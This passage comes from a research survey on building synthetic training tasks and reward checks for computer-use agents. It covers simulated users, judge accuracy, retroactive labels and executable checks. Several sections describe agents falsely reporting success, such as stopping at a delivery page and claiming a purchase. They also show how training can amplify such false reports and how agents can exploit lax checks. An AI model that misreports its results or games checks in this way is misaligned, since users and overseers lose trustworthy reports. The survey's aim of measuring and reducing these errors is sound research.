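One student asked only "Session end date?" Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones. The generator had read the faculty's documents, much as a proposer reads an exploration, but its questions did not reflect which documents mattered most to students. Generating more questions would not have helped, because a random 165 of the generated questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set.

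The difference affected which search method looked best. A hybrid method put the right source in its top five results for 89.6% of the generated questions, ahead of the alternatives. For the students' questions, the rate was 52.7%, slightly behind a faster method at 54.5%. The student percentages cover only the 165 questions that had a source. The students wrote their questions for a survey, so the questions may be shorter than they would be in live use.

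*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares how real and simulated users ask for the same things. The researchers extracted users' goals from real conversations about coding and writing, and gave them to 24 simulated users, each of which talked to an assistant. A model described how every user behaved, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters. They measured the gap between real and simulated users with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

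For coding, the closest simulator scored 0.246 for distance from real users, while two groups of real users with similar goals scored 0.028. The gaps were larger for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulator examined in detail, rarely reproduced real users' terse messages and blunt orders, and it added greetings and thanks that they leave out. All the simulators were given real goals, so realistic goals don't ensure realistic wording.

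Customer service shows a similar gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 tasks with 31 simulated users. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more of their information at the start, which made the agent's job easier.

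These results transfer only partly to computer use, where a task is often a single instruction rather than a conversation. Missing pleasantries matter little there, but an agent trained only on complete instructions may still do badly when a user omits the date or file name.

### Do personas close the gap?

Raters found 94% of the sampled AgentSynth tasks relevant to the personas they were written for, so models can follow a persona. But tasks can fit their personas without being representative of real requests. If a pipeline writes two tasks for each of 250 personas on every site, a street-art enthusiast gets the same weight as an office worker who uses the software all day. Correct weights would require data on who uses the software and how often.

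More detailed personas may not add much variety either. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) reports that personas increased the variety of words in models' responses, but detailed descriptions did no better than brief ones. Personas also made response lengths less varied. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated people became more alike as their descriptions became more detailed.

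Mixing models helps slightly. When Mehri and colleagues drew simulated users at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the gap for coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226, still about eight times the gap between real users.

*Fara-1.5* (2026) addresses wording more directly by varying the phrasing style as well as the persona. Its pipeline also keeps deliberately vague tasks if a model rates them as realistic, which could bring back some of the short, incomplete requests that other pipelines exclude. But those ratings may reflect the same assumptions about how people write as the proposer's tasks do.

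### Coverage and frequency

Matching the frequencies of real requests isn't always the right aim for training. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes competing requirements to reflect what people do and to cover every function an agent may need. Its pipeline combines tasks from real users, tasks built from real documents, and subtasks that agents have failed. *MobileGUI-RL* argues for coverage on the grounds that real use is so concentrated on common actions that an agent trained on it would handle unusual requests badly.

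In the Warsaw study, a system that returned the same five popular pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, as high as the best search method tested. An agent trained or tested only on the most frequent requests could likewise do well without learning much of the software.

A developer can therefore train on a broad set of tasks and use real requests to decide how much each kind of task counts in the test. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before deployment. That is enough to detect large errors in the synthetic set's mix of topics. If 27 of 100 independent requests concern one topic, its true share is probably between 18% and 36%, so a synthetic set in which it makes up 8% underrepresents it.

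## How often failures are labeled as successes

A goal paired with a trajectory that never reaches it is bad training data, even if many users share that goal. Forward and reverse synthesis both produce such pairs, but different mistakes cause them.

### Mistakes by the judge and by the labeler

In forward synthesis, a failure is labeled a success when a judge accepts an attempt that missed the goal. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases. One agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It stopped after putting the box in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase. Another agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description.

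In reverse synthesis, the labeler may create a false success label in the strict sense by writing a goal that the trajectory didn't reach, such as "Buy the cheapest teapot" for an exploration that ended at the delivery page.

The labeler may also omit a condition. Suppose the exploring agent filters for blue teapots under £20 and adds one to the basket, and the label is "Put a teapot in the basket." The trajectory fulfils the label, but an agent that imitates it learns to apply filters nobody asked for. If the label leaves out an action with a lasting effect, such as signing the customer up for a newsletter, most users would call the attempt a failure.

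Finally, the label may include steps that no user would need, as in "Open the help page, go back, and put the cheapest teapot in the basket." A judge that checks only for success should accept this pair.

### When one model writes and checks the label

A model that mistakes a delivery quote for a purchase when writing a label will probably make the same mistake when checking it. Suppose 15 of 100 labels are wrong. A separate judge that catches 80% of the wrong labels leaves three. If the judge is the same model and repeats its misreading in 10 of the 15 cases, it misses those 10 and catches four of the other five, leaving 11 wrong labels.

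AgentHER's labeler rates its own goals, and applying a confidence threshold to those ratings cut the share of invalid goals from 15.0% to 5.9%. This suggests that a model can catch some of its own mistakes. The lower share with a second model is partly due to a filter for trajectories with serious errors.

Ding argues that asking one model the same question twice, without randomness, gives no independent evidence. However, agents trained on labels checked by two different models scored only about 0.5 points higher than agents trained on labels checked twice by one model at different randomness settings. Two models can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty evidence. For example, NNetNav's labeler and judge read the same descriptions of page changes, so an error in those descriptions can mislead both.

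A judge can also tailor its success criteria to what the agent did. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that this tends to happen when a model writes the criteria and applies them in a single call, so its verifier writes the criteria from the task alone.

A reverse pipeline could do the same by showing a separate model the finished instruction without the trajectory. For "Buy the cheapest teapot", that model would probably require an order confirmation, so the trajectory that ended at the delivery page would fail.

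### Feasible goals make labels more accurate

If a share s of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share r of the successes and a share f of the failures, then the share of accepted pairs that are true is s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·f), as with PAE's judge.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successes and 10% of failures. If 20% of 1,000 attempts succeed, it accepts 160 successes and 80 failures, so 67% of the attempts it accepts are real successes. If 60% succeed, the same judge accepts 480 successes and 40 failures, and the share rises to 92% because there are fewer failures to accept.

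Before judging, the ratio of true to false pairs is s / (1 − s). The judge multiplies this ratio by r / f, which is 8 in this example. A higher success rate therefore improves the labels even with the same judge. In AutoPlay, letting the proposer explore the apps first raised the completion rate from 21% to 46%.

In reverse synthesis, s is the share of labels that fit their trajectories before filtering. This was 85% in AgentHER, so the example judge would raise the share to 98%. The confidence threshold raised it to only 94%, which corresponds to an r / f of about 2.8. The threshold may have done worse because the labeler was rating its own work, or because a wrong label written to fit a trajectory is harder to spot than an ordinary failure.

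In Ding's simple model, the data helps on balance despite its false labels if the harm from a false pair is less than the benefit of a true pair multiplied by the same ratio. When 67% of the pairs are true, a false pair can do up to twice as much harm as a true one does good. When 92% are true, it can do up to 12 times as much.

### Measured accuracy of judges

*AgentRewardBench* measures r and f for real judges. Its 1,302 trajectories come from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, which attempted 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts recorded whether each attempt succeeded, had unintended side effects or got stuck repeating actions. In a sample where each attempt had two annotators, the pair agreed on whether it succeeded 89.3% of the time.

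Lù and colleagues then compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with these labels on the 1,106 test trajectories. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 61.5% when given the text of the final page and 64.5% when given a screenshot instead, so either way more than a third of the attempts it accepted had failed. No judge reached 70%, and NNetNav's judge was the least precise, at 52.5%.

Giving GPT-4o mini the final page made little difference to its precision, which was 60.7% with neither the page's text nor its screenshot and 62.1% with both. The model apparently relied mostly on the agent's account of what it had done.

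Newer judges are more precise but miss more successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on 292 of these trajectories, using only text. Claude Opus 5.5 had 89.3% precision and 54.3% recall, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning had 81.1% precision and 65.2% recall.

Precision depends on how many attempts succeeded, so the table shows these results converted into r and f, along with what the formula gives for them. The share of failures accepted is estimated from the published precision and recall. The estimate assumes that 27% of attempts succeeded in the full test set, as the four agents' success rates suggest, and that 92 of 292 succeeded in the smaller one.

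| Judge | Successes accepted (r) | Failures accepted (f) | True pairs if s = 20% | True pairs if s = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav's judge | 82% | 28% | 43% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini, page text | 86% | 20% | 52% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 65% | 7% | 70% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 3% | 82% | 96% |

If 20% of attempts succeed, it takes about six attempts to get one true pair with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and about nine with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5, the stricter judge, is probably still the better choice, since ZeroGUI's strictest voting rule also produced the best agent. But if the successes it misses are mostly on one kind of task, the agent gets too little practice at that kind.

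The expert labels may also overcount successes. Rosset and colleagues checked 30 attempts that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had marked as successful and disputed eight of them. In one, the agent had to find an item with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. With only 30 cases, the true share of disputed successes could be from about 14% to 44%.

### Judges may accept more failures on feasible tasks

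The example with a success rate of 60% assumed that f stays at 10% when tasks become more feasible. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a September 2026 reanalysis of the *AgentRewardBench* data, casts doubt on this. It grouped the failed attempts by whether any other agent had solved the same task. The 14 model judges accepted an average of 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved.

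One possible explanation is that failed attempts at feasible tasks often come close to success. In the teapot shop, an agent that adds the second-cheapest teapot leaves a basket that looks right, whereas an agent looking for a nonexistent order history produces nothing that looks like success. Another is that the experts mislabeled some successes as failures.

When Li controlled for differences between agents and between benchmarks, the effect roughly halved. Its direction was still the same for all 15 evaluators, which include the benchmarks' own rule-based checks, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero for only four.

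If the judge accepts 25% of failures (f = 0.25), the share of true pairs at a 60% success rate is 83% instead of 92%. The judge then accepts 100 failures per 1,000 attempts, compared with 80 when only 20% of attempts succeeded. But it also accepts three times as many successes, so the share of true pairs is still higher than the 67% at the 20% success rate. It would fall back to 67% if the judge accepted 60% of failures.

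False acceptance also tended to rise with the agent's ability. On the same tasks, all 15 evaluators accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than failures by the other agents. They accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest, less often. With only four agents, this pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

Li then tested both patterns on 35 coding agents, with three models judging whether each agent's code change had fixed a software problem. The link with ability was strong, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. But the link with feasibility reversed, and the judges accepted fewer failed fixes for problems that other agents had solved. The f = 0.25 calculation is therefore cautious for web tasks but may not apply to other software.

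The ability pattern matters for reinforcement learning, where the agent improves while the judge usually stays the same. If the agent's remaining failures become more convincing as it trains, f rises. The higher success rate offsets at least some of this effect. The study also compared different agents instead of following one through training.

### Better criteria for success

Clearer criteria can make a judge stricter. Agent-as-Annotators does this simply, with hints about expected outcomes, and the Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues takes the idea further. It writes a list of separate criteria for the task and finds the most relevant screenshots for each one. It then scores the criteria with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims that only the agent's account supports. It also checks for side effects, such as extra items in a cart.

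The researchers compared the verifier's labels with human labels on two sets of attempts. The verifier accepted 1% of the failures in the first set and 8% in the second, while two older judges accepted between 22% and 60%. The 8% is the better estimate because the researchers had repeatedly tested the verifier on the first set while developing it. The verifier also rejected about a third of the successes in each set.

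Although the judge was strict, its published scores on the 8% set imply that nearly four in ten of the attempts it accepted were failures, because only about one in six attempts in that set had succeeded.

A stronger model alone helped less. When the older *WebVoyager* judge used the same model as the new verifier, its false acceptance rate on one set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

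Criteria can also be wrong. Models often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as ticket prices when the user had asked only for an event and songs by its performers. Mistakes like these make the judge reject real successes.

Another approach is to tune the criteria on attempts with known outcomes. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revise a written rubric by comparing a judge model's verdicts with the true outcomes, and keep the version whose verdicts agree best with the outcomes of separate examples. They don't change the judge model.

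On a customer-service benchmark, replacing a generic rubric with a tuned one cut false acceptance from 17.3% to 11.5%. That is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The difference comes from only three attempts, which the generic rubric accepted and the tuned one rejected. If the effect is real and the judge still accepts 80% of successes, the share of accepted pairs that are true would rise from 54% to 63% when the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts. The result may not apply to computer use or to larger judges, because neither benchmark in the study has agents operate ordinary software through its interface and the judge had only 7 billion parameters.

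### Inspecting the software after the attempt

Better criteria can't help if the recorded screens don't show the result. An agent may save a file without reopening it, so no screenshot shows what the file contains. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the verifier use the software after the agent has stopped.

A judge model writes a list of checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the recorded evidence doesn't settle the verdict, the judge sends the unresolved checks to a second model, the probe, which opens menus or files in the live software and returns what it finds. The judge can do this twice. In one case, a check was whether the agent had disabled a presentation program's presenter console. The judge's request specified which menu contained the setting, and the probe found it in two steps. When another judge's request specified only the condition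 to check, the probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting.

Wang and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning on *OSWorld* tasks, using the benchmark's checks as the true outcomes. Judging without probing increases both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. The judge gets only one try at judging each of the agent's attempts, because probing changes the software and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the same final state.

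On *OSWorld*, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the real checks 74.1% of the time without probing and 82.0% with up to two rounds of probing. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, reached 81.9% using the same procedure without this training. Averaged across *OSWorld*, a phone benchmark and a web benchmark, the trained judge agreed 74.1% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for untrained judges. On the web benchmark alone, it agreed only 62.8% of the time.

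Using VeriCUA as the reward also helped train an agent. Before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 *OSWorld* tasks at least once in four tries. It solved 127 after training with ZeroGUI's judge and 132 after training with VeriCUA.

During that training, VeriCUA's verdicts were wrong 18.6% of the time, but it rejected only 4.6% of the successes, so it must have accepted more than 18.6% of the failures. Most of its errors were failures labeled as successes, perhaps because it inspected the software after only about 4% of attempts.

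This method suits forward synthesis better, because the instruction already exists when the attempt ends. In reverse synthesis, the software would have to stay in its final state until the labeler wrote an instruction and the judge turned it into checks. That is possible in a virtual machine, but not with old recordings or video tutorials.

### Error rates of retroactive labels

No published study appears to have compared forward and reverse data in the same human audit. AgentHER seems to provide the only human-rated error rates for retroactive labels on computer-use tasks, at 2.9% to 5.9% after filtering. In forward synthesis, 38.5% of the attempts that ZeroGUI's voting judge accepted were failures. PAE's 8.6% disagreement with human raters suggests that about a fifth of its agent's accepted attempts were also failures.

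These figures favor reverse synthesis, but they aren't comparable because the raters, software and agents all differed. AgentHER's raters also checked whether the observations supported the new goal, not whether a user would be satisfied, and its trajectories didn't come from free exploration.

For NNetNav, only the judge's accuracy is known, and only on attempts at tasks written in advance. Assuming the judge is equally accurate on retroactive labels, 75% of the pairs it accepts would be correct if half of the labels were correct before filtering, and 94% would be correct if 85% of the labels were.

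A fair audit would show raters pairs of instructions and trajectories without revealing which came first. The raters would record whether the trajectory fulfils the instruction, whether it does anything else with a lasting effect, and whether the instruction includes steps nobody would need. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one would take about 435 pairs from each method.

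## Tasks that come with a program to check them

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every new attempt at a goal, so an accurate label for one finished attempt isn't enough. Several 2026 systems therefore have models write an executable check along with each task.

### What a relabeled trajectory lacks

Suppose a labeler has correctly written "Put the cheapest teapot in the basket" for an exploration of the teapot shop. The instruction and exploration together give one positive example and, if someone saved the shop's database, a correct end state. If another agent adds the same teapot by a different route, its basket will have a different timestamp and its list of recently viewed products will differ, so a program that compared the full databases would mark this as a failure. Someone has to decide which parts of the state matter to the instruction and write a check that tests only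 those.

Failed attempts need scores too, because ZeroGUI's update, GRPO, compares the attempts at each task with one another. *UI-Mate* therefore keeps failed attempts in this stage of training unless a fault in the environment spoiled them.

### How training amplifies errors in the reward

In a fixed dataset, false success labels stay as common as the filter left them. An agent that learns from its own accepted attempts produces more of whatever the reward accepts. Suppose behavior i makes up a share qᵢ of the agent's attempts and the reward accepts a share aᵢ of them. After k rounds of filtered imitation, if the agent reproduces the accepted mix exactly, the behavior's share is

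qᵢaᵢᵏ / Σⱼ qⱼaⱼᵏ.

Suppose an agent told to buy a teapot places the order in 20% of its attempts. In another 5% it stops at the delivery page and falsely reports a purchase, and in the remaining 75% it fails obviously. The judge accepts 80% of the real purchases, all of the false reports and none of the obvious failures. After one round of training on the accepted attempts, false reports make up 24% of attempts, and after ten rounds they make up 70%. Over those ten rounds the acceptance rate rises from 21% to 94%, so the training curve looks excellent.

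The same formula applies to programs. A program that checks the wrong thing accepts the same wrong result every time, so an agent can easily learn the mistake. But a program can read files and databases that no screenshot shows, and developers can test and repair it before training starts.

### VeriGen's loop

*ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a task generator called VeriGen. An earlier dataset has a similar name. VeriGen uses disposable copies of a desktop system and divides the work among three models.

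1. A proposer reads documents about an application, interacts with a live copy, and writes an instruction, a starting state and a check.
2. A judger reviews the task without running it, asking whether the instruction is clear and meaningful and whether the logic of the check is sound.
3. A checker does a dry run. It carries out actions in the software to see whether the goal is reachable and whether the check scores the result correctly.
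4. The two verdicts decide whether the task goes back for another round.

In one example, the agent has to change the style of all the text in an office document. The checking program saves the file, collects the style of every text element, and returns 1 only if they all have the required style. A dry run can expose faults like the invented web addresses in PAE's checking functions.

VeriGen then creates new tasks based on how the agent it has helped to train performs. When the agent fails a task, VeriGen finds the first step where the agent strayed from the goal and splits the task into easier ones, each with its own starting state and check. When the agent succeeds, VeriGen combines similar tasks, such as several on the same spreadsheet, into a harder one and chains their checks.

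The pipeline produced more than 24,000 candidate tasks, and Lv and colleagues kept nearly 3,000 of them for reinforcement learning. Each accepted task cost about a dollar, far less than a hand-made *OSWorld* task, which took hours of work.

Difficulty is one reason to discard so many. Each task gets eight attempts per round, and eight identical rewards teach GRPO nothing. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of rounds. At a success rate of 50%, the eight outcomes are identical in under 1% of rounds. Lv and colleagues therefore drop tasks with initial pass rates outside a range such as 10% to 90%, and then sample mostly by the weight

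w = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²)),

where p is a running estimate of the agent's success rate on the task. A task at 50% gets 3.6 times the weight of one at 10%.

Qwen3.5-9B improved from 43.9% to 68.7% on OSWorld and reached 54.0% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. Without the weighted sampling, it reached 63.7% on OSWorld. The training tasks built from the agent's own attempts added 4.1 points on OSWorld, or about 15 of the benchmark's tasks.

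The full gain of 24.8 points is harder to interpret because the run "without VeriGen" is the untrained model, so the gain doesn't show how VeriGen's tasks compare with tasks from another source. The training tasks also cover the same applications as the test, but an audit of 1,049 training tasks generated for *OSWorld* found none with the same instructions as a test task and only two near-duplicates.

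### A check can pass its own test and still be wrong

*UI-Mate* states the minimum that a check R must satisfy. If E₀ is the starting state and E* a reference state in which the task is complete, then

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

The first half of the condition rules out tasks that are already done, and the second rules out checks that nothing can pass. For "Put the cheapest teapot in the basket", the basket is empty in E₀ and contains the £12 blue teapot in E*. A check that returns 1 whenever the basket contains at least one item meets the condition, because it returns 0 on E₀ and 1 on E*, but it also rewards an agent that adds a cup instead.

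A check can also meet the condition and still reject correct answers. A check that looks for the blue teapot's product number rejects an agent that picks a green one at the same price. And if the model that built the reference overlooked a £9 teapot on the second page, a check based on that reference would reject the correct answer.

*UI-Mate* tries to catch such errors in two ways. A separate model writes the check from the task specification, without information about how the reference state was produced. The pipeline then constructs two more states as probes. The check should reject a plausible wrong result, such as the second-cheapest teapot in the basket, and accept a different correct result, such as the green teapot. Later attempts by real agents expose further problems, and any repaired check must pass the original condition and both probes again.

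### Three other ways to write the check

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of application skills and user roles instead of exploring. The starting state is filled with generated documents and real files from the internet. One model writes both the instruction and the check, so the same misreading can affect both. The system runs the check's code in a sandbox and returns any errors to the model. A reference agent then attempts the tasks, and the researchers compare its pass rates under the check and under a reward model. People inspect a sample of the tasks where the two rates differ widely.

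EvoCUA learns from failures without GRPO. It finds the first step where a failed attempt differs from a successful one, and trains the agent to prefer the better action there. It also trains the agent to stop and reconsider after such a mistake. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained this way, and also trained to imitate successful attempts, scored 56.7% on *OSWorld*, compared with 41.0% for its base model.

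*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds the tools for checking tasks before writing the tasks, which reverses the usual order. For each of 33 applications, a coding agent works out what state can be read and writes commands to read it, for instance by querying a browser's debugging interface or a settings database. A proposer then writes user goals without seeing the list of commands, so that it doesn't propose only goals that are easy to check. If checking a goal requires readable state that no command covers yet, the coding agent adds a command. Wei and colleagues tested agents on the resulting 1,000 tasks and also released the tasks for training.

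*SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates the software too. Its pipeline wrote 182 desktop applications, and an agent tested each one using a mouse and keyboard. Over two rounds of repair, the average pass rate on these tests rose from 54.9% to 91.5%. Tasks may use only functions that passed, so the test results are evidence that each task is feasible.

Jin and colleagues describe programmatic checks for their 120-task benchmark, but SoftwareGym's training run didn't use programs as rewards. They used two GPT-5.5 judges to select trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the share of 244 *OSWorld* tasks that Qwen3.5-9B solved at least once in three tries rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. This shows that practice in invented software transfers to real software, but it isn't evidence of the quality of the checks.

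| System | What precedes the goal | Writer of the check | Tests of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCUA | Documents and live interaction; later, the trained agent's attempts | The proposer | Review by a second model, dry run by a third |
| EvoCUA | A list of skills and prepared files | The model that writes the instruction | Sandbox run, comparison with a reward model, spot checks |
| OpenComputer | A survey of each application's readable state | A coding agent, as reusable commands | Software tests and comparison with a model's verdicts on real attempts |
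| SoftwareGym | Tests of the application's functions | The task generator | Consistency rules; people verified the benchmark tasks |

### Qwen-CUA's 40,000 tasks

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), by Bai, Bai, Fan and colleagues, applies the method at very large scale. The developers built about 40,000 tasks with checks and ran tens of thousands of environments at once on nearly 100,000 virtual processors. Many of the environments imitate popular web services, and a program can fill these imitations with data, inspect them and reset them. The developers audited the tasks against reference outcomes and real attempts.

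For long tasks, they divide a workflow into dependent phases and give each phase a completion state that a program can verify. The saved state at the end of one phase becomes the start of the next. AgentSynth also built long tasks from short ones, but here the phases must depend on each other.

Before reinforcement learning, the current agent attempts every task eight times, and the developers keep the tasks with at least one success and at least one failure. This removes tasks whose checks always pass or never pass. It can't remove a check that a common shortcut satisfies, because a task that the agent "solves" half the time looks ideal. Suppose an impossible task gets past the audit with a check that wrongly accepts 10% of attempts. The task has a 57% chance of being kept, and every success rewarded on it during training is then false.

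Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on *OSWorld-Verified*, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7. Executable rewards can explain only part of that gain. In the final reinforcement learning run, the average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 at the best checkpoint and ended at 0.762. The developers also refreshed the demonstrations between runs and recorded people using programs such as Blender, where an agent rarely succeeds by chance and so rarely earns a reward.

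### Are these forward systems?

All of these systems write the instruction before the attempts they train on, so they are forward by definition. Reinforcement learning mostly requires this order, because the agent has to learn from its own attempts. But the proposer usually has some information about the environment when it writes a task. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of exploring before setting goals. Its generator explores a simulated personal computer, including its websites, services and files, and then writes the task and the check together.

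VeriGen can turn part of a failed attempt into a new task. This resembles OS-Genesis, except that VeriGen also writes a check for the new goal.

Besides a goal, an explored trajectory could supply E₀ and E* from its first and last states, provided the label is accurate and the software can restore those states. The last state is reachable through the interface because an agent reached it that way, whereas a reference state that a generator writes directly into files or a database might not be. A model would still have to write the check and test it on other states.

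### How often the checks are wrong

Wei and colleagues looked for errors in the checks by running an agent on 450 easy tasks and comparing each check's result with a model's reading of the same attempt. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The check was wrong on 76 of those, or about one in six of all the tasks, and automatic repair fixed 68 of the 76. On a separate set of 120 attempts judged by people, the repairs raised the checks' agreement with the human verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%. The final checks agreed with people on 113 of the 120 attempts, compared with 95 for a model judge. One error that only the program could catch was typing two values into a single spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring ones, which looks almost right in a screenshot.

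The comparison can't reveal errors that the check and the model share. The figures also describe overall agreement, which doesn't show how many failed attempts pass the checks.

ScaleCUA's audit counted both kinds of error, and the result is less reassuring. Experts reviewed 160 attempts and agreed with the checks on 82.5% of them. The checks accepted 11 failures and rejected 17 successes. Most of the attempts had succeeded, so there were few failures to accept. On the *OSWorld* applications, the experts counted only 18 failures in 100 attempts, and the checks accepted nine of them. On the scientific software, the checks accepted two of 25 failures.

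The checks accepted half of the 18 failures, a worse rate than that of many model judges, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 29% to 71%. They also rejected 13 of the 82 successes on the *OSWorld* applications. At these rates, if an agent completed half of its tasks, only 63% of its rewarded attempts would be successes. Lv and colleagues also report that 94.5% of the generated checks execute, but a check can run without errors and still test the wrong thing.

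The agent still improved greatly on *OSWorld*, which uses checks written by people, so these rewards were good enough to learn from. They may work less well in a longer training run if the agent finds results that the training checks wrongly accept.

Stricter validation yields fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues collect six trial attempts per task and require the program, a model judge and an agent that inspects the system to agree on all six. They also give models wrong feedback about the outcome to see whether the verdicts change. The pipeline yielded 341 tasks, and training on those alone still improved two models on eight other benchmarks.

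### Tasks that no program can check

A check needs software that a program can reset and read. Live websites suit this poorly because their content changes, their state is hard to restore, and an exploring agent might place a real order. Imitation applications avoid these problems but take work to build. Each of SoftwareGym's applications cost about $71 and took about four hours of computing. They seem to be decent substitutes. In the three-try test on *OSWorld*, agents trained on the same amount of data from *OSWorld*'s own applications solved 61.5% of the tasks, compared with 57.0% for the SoftwareGym agent. The average scores for a single try were closer, at 48.1% and 46.8%.

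Requiring a check also limits which tasks are chosen, which is a more persistent problem. A pipeline with this requirement will produce tasks like "Put the cheapest teapot in the basket" and drop ones like "Find a teapot my mother would like", which has no obvious check, however often customers ask for it. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks, a small number next to the 1,000 they finished, because at least one criterion needed a visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. But that count covers only tasks that were proposed and that survived the earlier filters, which removed short and simple tasks. A model asked for desktop tasks with definite results may never generate open-ended ones.

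According to *UI-Mate*, data production is also biased toward tasks that are easy to set up, so short tasks in a single application accumulate while long ones across several applications stay rare. Its developers track coverage with a tree of application skills and generate more tasks for the parts with few. Like Qwen-CUA's developers, they also add recordings of people doing real work. Those recordings go into supervised fine-tuning, so the agent sees such tasks done but doesn't practice them during reinforcement learning unless someone can score its attempts.
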